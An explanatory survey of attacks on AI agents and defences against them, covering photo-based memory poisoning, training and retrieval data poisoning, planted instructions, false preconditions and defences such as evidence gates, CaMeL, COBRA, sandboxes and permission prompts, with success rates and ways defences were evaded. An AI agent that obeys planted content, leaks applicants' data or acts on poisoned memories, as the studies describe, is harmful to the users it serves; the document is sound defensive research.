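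Chu found in April 2026 that none of the benchmarks in his survey tested attacks that last across sessions. In a paper from the same month, Qian built a simulated benchmark for such attacks, with 1,000 sessions of shopping, interior design and travel planning. The final recommendation matched the attacker's goal in 85.1% of cases. Some of these matches would have happened without the attack, since the attacker's brand may sell a suitable desk. After several checks, Qian attributes 82.3% to the poisoned memory. But in another test, removing the photo lowered the match rate by 75.4 percentage points, which suggests that the photo's own effect is closer to that figure.

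The attacker didn't have to guess the user's request exactly. Even when only 30% of the requests overlapped with those the attacker had prepared for, the attributed success rate was 61.2%. The attack also worked on assistants built on GPT-4V, Qwen-VL-Max and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at rates from 74% to 80%. Nobody seems to have repeated it on the models of late 2026.

Qian's attacker has two advantages that a real one might lack. The retrieval loss compares the photo with the victim's other memories, which an outsider would have to guess. The success rates also leave out the step of getting the photo into the victim's memory, which Qian suggests could happen through shared or viral pictures. An attacker could easily poison their own assistant, but would gain little from doing so.

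### Planning again without the photo

Qian's defence, CognitiveGuard, has two stages. When a user uploads a photo, a diffusion model purifies it. When the assistant later retrieves memories for a request, it plans again with each one left out. The software then calculates

divergence = 1 − similarity(plan with the memory, plan without it),

where similarity compares the embeddings of the two plans. It flags a memory if the divergence exceeds 0.7, or if a language model judges the memory barely relevant to the request.

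| Defence | Recommendations matching the attacker's goal | Attributed to the photo | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.3% | None |
| Record of each photo's origin | 82.4% | 79.8% | 0.08 seconds |
| Purification alone | 48.7% | 45.2% | None (0.3 seconds per upload) |
| CognitiveGuard | 9.7% | 8.3% | 6.5 seconds, or 1.8 in parallel |

Recording a photo's origin hardly helped, because the file is the one somebody uploaded through the normal route. CognitiveGuard worked far better, but an attacker who knew how it worked and optimised against it raised the attack's attributed success rate from 8.3% to 24.7%. On healthcare requests, for which Qian hadn't calibrated the defence, the attributed success rate was 18.5% and the false alarm rate rose from 3.2% to 8.2%.

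A more basic objection is that the second stage detects whether a photo changes the plan, not whether it is false. An honest photo of a room full of oak furniture should change which desk the assistant recommends. Also, two poisoned photos with the same goal could both escape detection, because removing either one would leave the other to produce the same plan. Qian found that two such photos strengthen the attack, but left removing several memories at once to future work. Removing each pair from a set of five memories would take ten more plans.

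### Poisoned pairs in training and retrieval

An attacker can also make a model misread unaltered pictures by poisoning its training data. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) slightly changed the pixels in photos of Joe Biden until a model's vision encoder (the part that turns an image into numbers) processed them much like photos of Donald Trump. They paired each photo with a text about Biden. A person checking the data would see Biden next to a correct description, but the model learned to connect Trump's visual features with Biden's name.

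Xu and colleagues added these pairs to 3,500 clean ones and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model with about 7 billion weights. With 50 poisoned pairs, the model identified Trump as Biden in more than 95% of new photos. In a separate test, also with 50 poisoned pairs, it mistook a car's engine warning light for its low-fuel light about 80% of the time. Other poisoned models described junk food as healthy. The attack was less effective but usually still worked when Xu and colleagues prepared the photos on a different model from the one they fine-tuned. It often still worked after compression or random cropping, but they did not test any defence designed against poisoning.

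Some systems look up facts in a database of images and texts instead of relying on training. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attacked such a database by adding five false image-text pairs for each question they wanted the system to get wrong. The text in each pair repeats the question and supports the false answer, while the image helps the pair rank highly in searches. In the simplest version, the attacker copies the image that the user will submit. Across eight models, the system gave the attacker's answer 98% of the time, although the database held 481,782 genuine pairs. The attacker must know both the question and the image in advance.

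Copying the user's image can leave a visible mismatch, such as a photo of the White House beside a text about Buckingham Palace. In a stealthier version, Liu and colleagues generated an image that matched the false text, then altered its pixels so that the search treated it like the user's image. This worked 90% of the time. Purifying the images lowered the success of this version by 66 percentage points in a second database, but did almost nothing against copied images, which contain no hidden pattern. Purifying also lowered accuracy from 82% to 70% when there was no attack. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that these attacks are easier when the images and texts in a database are only loosely related.

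### When two readings fail together

An agent can check a picture by getting a second description of it and comparing the two. For both to be false, the attacker needs

P(both false) = P(first false) × P(second false, given that the first is false).

Wu and colleagues report rates of 92% for the captioner and 38% for GPT-4o's own captions. If the errors were independent, both would occur together about 35% of the time (0.92 × 0.38). One picture would have to carry both alterations within the same pixel limit, which might make each less effective. But an attacker can also optimise the picture against both models together, and then the errors are no longer independent.

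Wu and colleagues tried a check of this kind. GPT-4o captioned every picture separately and replaced the captioner's text if the two disagreed. This reduced the success rate of the attack on the captioner to nearly zero. Telling GPT-4o to trust the images over the text, or to stop if they conflicted, had no effect. The check takes a lot of computation, since 70% of the pages in the study had more than ten images. It also always uses GPT-4o's caption when the two disagree, so an attacker who makes GPT-4o miscaption an image can get past it. Wu and colleagues put the upper limit on that attack's success rate at 38%.

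An agent that stopped whenever the two captions conflicted, instead of replacing one with the other, would be safer, because an attack would have to make both captions support the same falsehood. But the agent would also stop when the captions conflicted without an attack, and any seller could block it with a picture that misled only one of the models. Comparing captions can also miss a change to a single detail. *V-Attack* (2025) describes a way to change what a model reports about one object in a picture, and two one-sentence captions could agree while neither mentioned that object.

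Models are more likely to misread the same image if they process images alike. Qian and Kang altered photos to fool a CLIP encoder and then tried them on other encoders. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on the original encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, which is closely related to CLIP, and 45% and 39% on two less similar encoders. Qian also found that altered photos transferred poorly to DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. Requiring CLIP and DINOv2 to agree on which memories to retrieve weakened the attack but made the recommendations worse.

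Qian and Kang's strongest defence uses a separate text reader to check the price before the agent clicks. It lowered the attack's success rate from 82% to 12%. Adding an encoder trained to resist altered images lowered it to 9%, but with both defences, accuracy on unaltered pages fell from 96% to 87%. The price check works because the attack doesn't change the printed price. Qian and Kang note that an attacker could also target the text reader, and Lin and colleagues' attack on the strokes of letters suggests that this is feasible.

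An agent can also check a product's photo against its description, but this adds little if the attacker wrote the description, even when a completely different model reads it. In Wu and colleagues' simplified test, text about the real product cut the success rate of a small altered picture from 29% to 13%. On a real shopping site, however, the same seller usually supplies both the photo and the description and can make them agree. The poisoned pairs in Shadowcast and the stealthier version of Poisoned-MRAG would pass this check by design. A manufacturer's catalogue or the shop's own price database would be a better check, because the seller can't change it by editing a listing.

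## Requiring evidence before an agent acts

A shopping agent could refuse to buy anything until the shop's database confirmed the price. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) makes this kind of check a general rule. A model may propose an action, but software carries it out only if separate evidence supports the facts that make the action safe. The model's own description of its input never counts as evidence.

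### Obeying a command and believing a falsehood

Zhang and colleagues want to prevent what they call hallucination-to-action conversion, in which an unsupported claim takes the place of an action-critical fact, or hides that the fact is missing, and so changes what the agent does. A fact is action-critical if reversing it would change the right decision about the action, given the same user request and rules. For example, a vendor's name is action-critical in a payment, whereas getting it wrong in a picture caption is only an error.

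"Unsupported" is broader here than "false". It includes any claim that rests only on untrusted content, so even a correct account number on an emailed invoice is unsupported until a trusted source confirms it.

An attacker can exploit an agent by planting a command, such as an instruction on an invoice to pay Alice, or by faking a precondition for an action. For example, the agent may enter a password on a page with a bank's logo because it mistakes the page for the bank's real site. The fake page contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands won't catch it.

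When Zhang and colleagues protected an agent only with safety instructions in its prompt, it carried out 51% of the unsafe actions that relied on planted commands and 86% of those that relied on false preconditions. The type of attack may not explain the whole gap, because all 1,000 false-precondition tasks came from one benchmark. The rate for planted commands also varied widely between benchmarks, falling to 17% on one that hid the commands in screenshots.

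### One email through the gate

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to an accountant, and a web page gives a false address for the accountant. The model reads the page and proposes an email with a recipient, a body and an attachment.

Software then looks up the schema for sending, which lists the facts the action requires: the recipient is trusted, the body reflects what the user wanted, and the attachment is allowed. Zhang and colleagues wrote schemas for five actions (clicking, typing, opening a web address, sending and extracting data). A click, for example, requires that the button exists at the position being clicked, fits the task and comes from a safe source.

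Separate verifiers, none of them language models, examine the page itself instead of the model's description of it. One parses the page's code, another reads the visible text, and a third reads the accessibility tree, the outline a browser provides for screen readers. Each issues certificates that record a fact, where the verifier found it, the verifier's confidence and a trust label. A verifier can certify that the accountant's supposed address appears on the page, but it labels the address as untrusted.

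Finally, a fixed rule, the gate, compares the certificates with the schema. It allows the action only if every required fact has a certificate with enough confidence and trust. If evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, the gate asks the user. If evidence contradicts the action or a required source is missing, it blocks the action. The false address has no trusted source, so the gate blocks the email. It could have allowed the email if the user had typed the address or the address had been on an approved list kept outside the page.

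### The chance of a wrong approval

An unsupported claim can get past the gate if the schema omits a necessary fact, if a software flaw lets the action bypass the gate, or if a verifier wrongly certifies the claim. Zhang and colleagues add up these chances to get an upper limit:

P(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + sum of ε_p.

Here δ_schema is the chance of an omission, δ_impl is the chance of a bypass, and ε_p is the chance of a false certificate for each unsupported fact p. Suppose the chance of an omission is 1% and the chance of a bypass is 0.1%. Suppose also that the recipient and the body are both unsupported, with false-certificate rates of 2% and 3%. The limit is then 1% + 0.1% + 2% + 3% = 6.1%.

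That limit is valid but looser than necessary. The gate requires a certificate for every fact, so it would have to receive false certificates for both the recipient and the body. That can't happen more often than the less likely of the two errors, so the limit falls to 1 + 0.1 + 2 = 3.1%.

Choosing realistic values is harder. An attacker looks for inputs that make a verifier err, so ε has to be the error rate under attack. Before Zhang and colleagues improved their text reader, swapping letters for lookalikes caused an error every time, so ε was 1 for that attack and the formula guaranteed no protection.

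A high rate of recovered facts can also understate how many schemas are incomplete. For 12 new tools, experts listed 50 required facts. GPT-5.4 recovered 46% of them by a strict count and 88% by a looser one. Automated testing and repair raised the looser figure to 96%, which left two facts missing. If those belonged to different tools, two of the 12 schemas (17%) were still incomplete. An expert then supplied the missing facts in under a minute per tool.

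### Multiplying error rates

To check a fact about where something came from, the gate consults several verifiers and accepts the fact only if at least one finds a trusted source and none finds an untrusted one. The chance that two verifiers are both wrong equals the product of their error rates only if their errors are independent. Independent verifiers with error rates of 2% and 5% would both be wrong 0.1% of the time, but if the same trick deceives both, the joint rate could be as high as 2%.

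Zhang and colleagues state the multiplication rule for errors that are independent in pairs, which is enough for two verifiers but not for three. For example, suppose one verifier errs when the first of two fair coins lands heads, another when the second lands heads, and a third when the coins match. Each errs half the time, and any two err independently. Multiplying these error rates gives a one-in-eight chance that all three err, but the actual chance is one in four, because all three err whenever both coins land heads.

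The multiplication also excludes any verifier that issues no certificate. In one set of tests, 40% of the false-precondition attacks got through when the gate consulted only one verifier.

The researchers also attacked two verifiers at once. None of 300 joint attacks on improved verifiers passed the gate, while all 100 on verifiers without the improvements did. Neither result shows whether the verifiers fail independently, because that can't be measured when they always fail or never fail. A useful test would need verifiers that fail some of the time.

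### What the tests support

The strongest evidence comes from direct attacks on the verifiers. At first, 15% of 1,500 attacks passed the gate. The team then made four changes, including detecting lookalike characters and checking the accessibility tree against the page's code. Afterwards, none of 1,700 attacks passed. The team also ran complete tasks, some in a live browser.

| Test | Unsafe cases | Wrongly allowed | 95% upper limit |
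|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on improved verifiers | 1,700 | 0 | 0.22% |
| 200 end-to-end tasks | 140 | 0 | 2.67% |
| 120 browser tasks | 85 | 0 | 4.3% |

With no failures in n cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.84 / (n + 3.84). The limits correctly count only the unsafe cases in n. Counting all 200 end-to-end tasks would have given a misleadingly low limit of 1.9%.

The upper limit of 0.22% is still too low, because the 1,700 attacks consist of 17 types with 100 variants each, and a verifier was deceived by either every variant of a type or none. If each type counts as one trial, the upper limit is about 18%. The team had also designed its improvements around these attacks, so the result is weak evidence about new ones. Four of the types still deceived the accessibility-tree verifier every time, and the gate stopped them only because it had other evidence. Zhang and colleagues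 describe all four changes as necessary, but they report the effect of removing only two.

An audit traced individual claims across 500 tasks and found 1,103 unsupported claims about action-critical facts. The percentages below are shares of those 1,103 claims.

| Agent | Claims that led to an unsafe action | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,103 | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 547 | 49.6% |
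| Evidence gate | 0 | 0% |

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the audit decided whether each claim was supported from the trust labels on its certificates, the same labels the gate uses. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged 150 of the claims from their text alone, it agreed with only a third of the labels. Zhang and colleagues argue that this low agreement shows why certificates are necessary, but it also means that nobody has independently checked the labels.

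A separate replay of 7,488 recorded tasks used "oracle" certificates, which the researchers assumed to be correct. The gate blocked all 4,805 unsafe actions and allowed every legitimate one. This confirms that the rule works as written, but it doesn't test how the system performs when verifiers make mistakes. When the model wrote its own certificates in the same replay, the gate allowed every unsafe action.

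A developer could instead have a second model judge each action. Five versions of a GPT-5.4 judge allowed 79% to 99% of unsafe actions. But with a different prompt, the same model allowed none of 40 ordinary unsafe actions and 7 of 30 designed to mislead it. A judge's quality evidently depends heavily on its prompt, so the first result is a poor guide to judges in general.

The gate interfered little with legitimate tasks in these tests. All 60 legitimate end-to-end tasks succeeded, as did 30 of 35 in the browser (85.7%). In the other five, the gate couldn't verify the site and prompted the user. Collecting the evidence took less than 200 milliseconds per task. But the researchers wrote these tasks, and an agent on the open web would encounter many more unapproved sites.

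### CaMeL and the origin of each value

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also prevents untrusted content from authorising an action, but it tracks where values come from instead of certifying what a page shows. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. A quarantined model reads emails, files and web pages, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy uses these records to allow or block the call.

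If the task is to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message, a command planted in the channel can't add a step, because the program is already written. It can still change the address that the quarantined model extracts, so a policy may refuse to send anything to an address from an untrusted source.

Such policies block many legitimate tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without policies, it completed 67% and 71% of legitimate tasks with two models, and attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs. With policies, no attack succeeded, but it completed only 37.5% of legitimate tasks with either model. Many ordinary tasks depend on untrusted data. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill as a file instructs, the account number has to come from the file. A policy that rejects the number blocks the payment, but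 one that accepts it would also accept a number from a forged file. Garby and colleagues consider this case out of scope for defences that track where data came from. An evidence gate could instead require the account number to match the company's vendor list.

Tracking where data came from also does little about errors in the privileged model. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL treats any fixed value that this model writes into the program as trusted. It would therefore accept an invented package name, and it might accept the command planted in a backdoored shell agent if the user's request contained the trigger.

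CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had one agent summarise job applications and pass the summary to a second agent to send. The summary contained a planted instruction. The second agent treated it as part of its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker, even though every agent ran CaMeL. Sending instructions and data through separate channels prevented this attack.

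### CaMeL on a screen

A planner that never sees the screen has to prepare for everything that might appear on it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such a planner in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Its programs had about 40 branches each, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without this protection, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

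The design prevents optimised patches from adding commands, but a false picture can still send the program down the wrong branch. In one attack, an advert contained a fake cookie notice. The program already had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and asking other models for a second opinion, but their attacks got past both checks. The evidence gate may have the same weakness, because its verifiers compare similar views of one page.

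### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. How much this helps depends on how narrow the permissions are. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) showed that attacks using false observations succeeded against a CaMeL-style agent in 65 of 74 attempts (87.8%), almost as often as against an unprotected one. Their defence, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the agent sees any page. These can restrict which site the agent contacts, which operation it performs and what values it sends. None of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, and it blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 runs.

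In another benchmark, a simple list of approved sites stopped all five attacks that sent the agent to a different site, but none of the 14 that misused the site it was already on. For example, a user might ask the agent to comment on a software project, while the attacker wants it to add an access key to another project on the same site. COBRA blocked all 19 attacks once it had a description of each site's operations. However, few sites publish such a description, and a language model has to translate the user's request into limits on the agent's actions. In a check of 30 cases, the model made one set of limits too strict and one too loose.

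COBRA can check only what the agent sends. If a checkout request contains a product number but no price, the agent still has to read the price from the screen, where an altered photo or a fake label could mislead it.

A sandbox restricts software more broadly, by limiting which files it can use and which servers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox needs both limits. A hijacked agent could send out private keys if its network access weren't limited, and it could escape the sandbox and regain network access if its file access weren't. A sandbox could stop a backdoored shell agent from downloading the attacker's script, unless the server hosting it was approved. But Anthropic also warns that an agent can leak data through any connection it is allowed to make, and damage any project files it is allowed to edit. A sandbox also wouldn't block a payment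 to the wrong vendor through an approved bank.

### Asking a person

Human confirmation could catch errors that software misses, but people get used to approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

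An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the classifier, and the testers had less to lose than they would on their own computers, but these caveats don't easily explain the decline during a session.

People seem to pay more attention when a request is less routine. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. So making fewer requests may help. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use. A gate that asks only when evidence is missing could also keep requests rare, though asking about five of every 35 legitimate tasks, as in the browser test, may still be too often.

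The details in the request also matter. A bookkeeper who sees only "Pay Contoso 4,100 euros?" can't tell that the agent took the account number from a forged invoice. If the request shows the new number beside the one used last month, the bookkeeper can see that they differ and check the new one.

### An attacker who controls every channel

Whoever runs a web page normally writes its code, its visible text and the labels that become its accessibility tree. Three verifiers that each read one of these may therefore agree because the same person falsified all three. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues rely on sources outside the page: the user's request, the browser's record of which site sent the page, and lists of approved sites. They acknowledge that their multiplication rule no longer applies if an attacker also controls the browser's record. In a separate test, attackers who could remove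 or rename the data fields a verifier relied on succeeded in 428 of 600 attempts.

An attacker doesn't always need that much control. If someone breaks into a real vendor's website and changes the bank details, the page still comes from the approved site, and its code and text agree. A gate that accepts the site as proof would allow the payment. CaMeL would have to treat the site as trusted or refuse its data, and in a sandbox the transfer would look ordinary. A person who checked the website would find the same false details.

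Stopping this payment requires evidence that the attacker can't alter, such as the account number used for earlier payments or a phone call to a number already on file. A bank can also hold the first payment to any new account for a day, which gives the real vendor time to notice the change.
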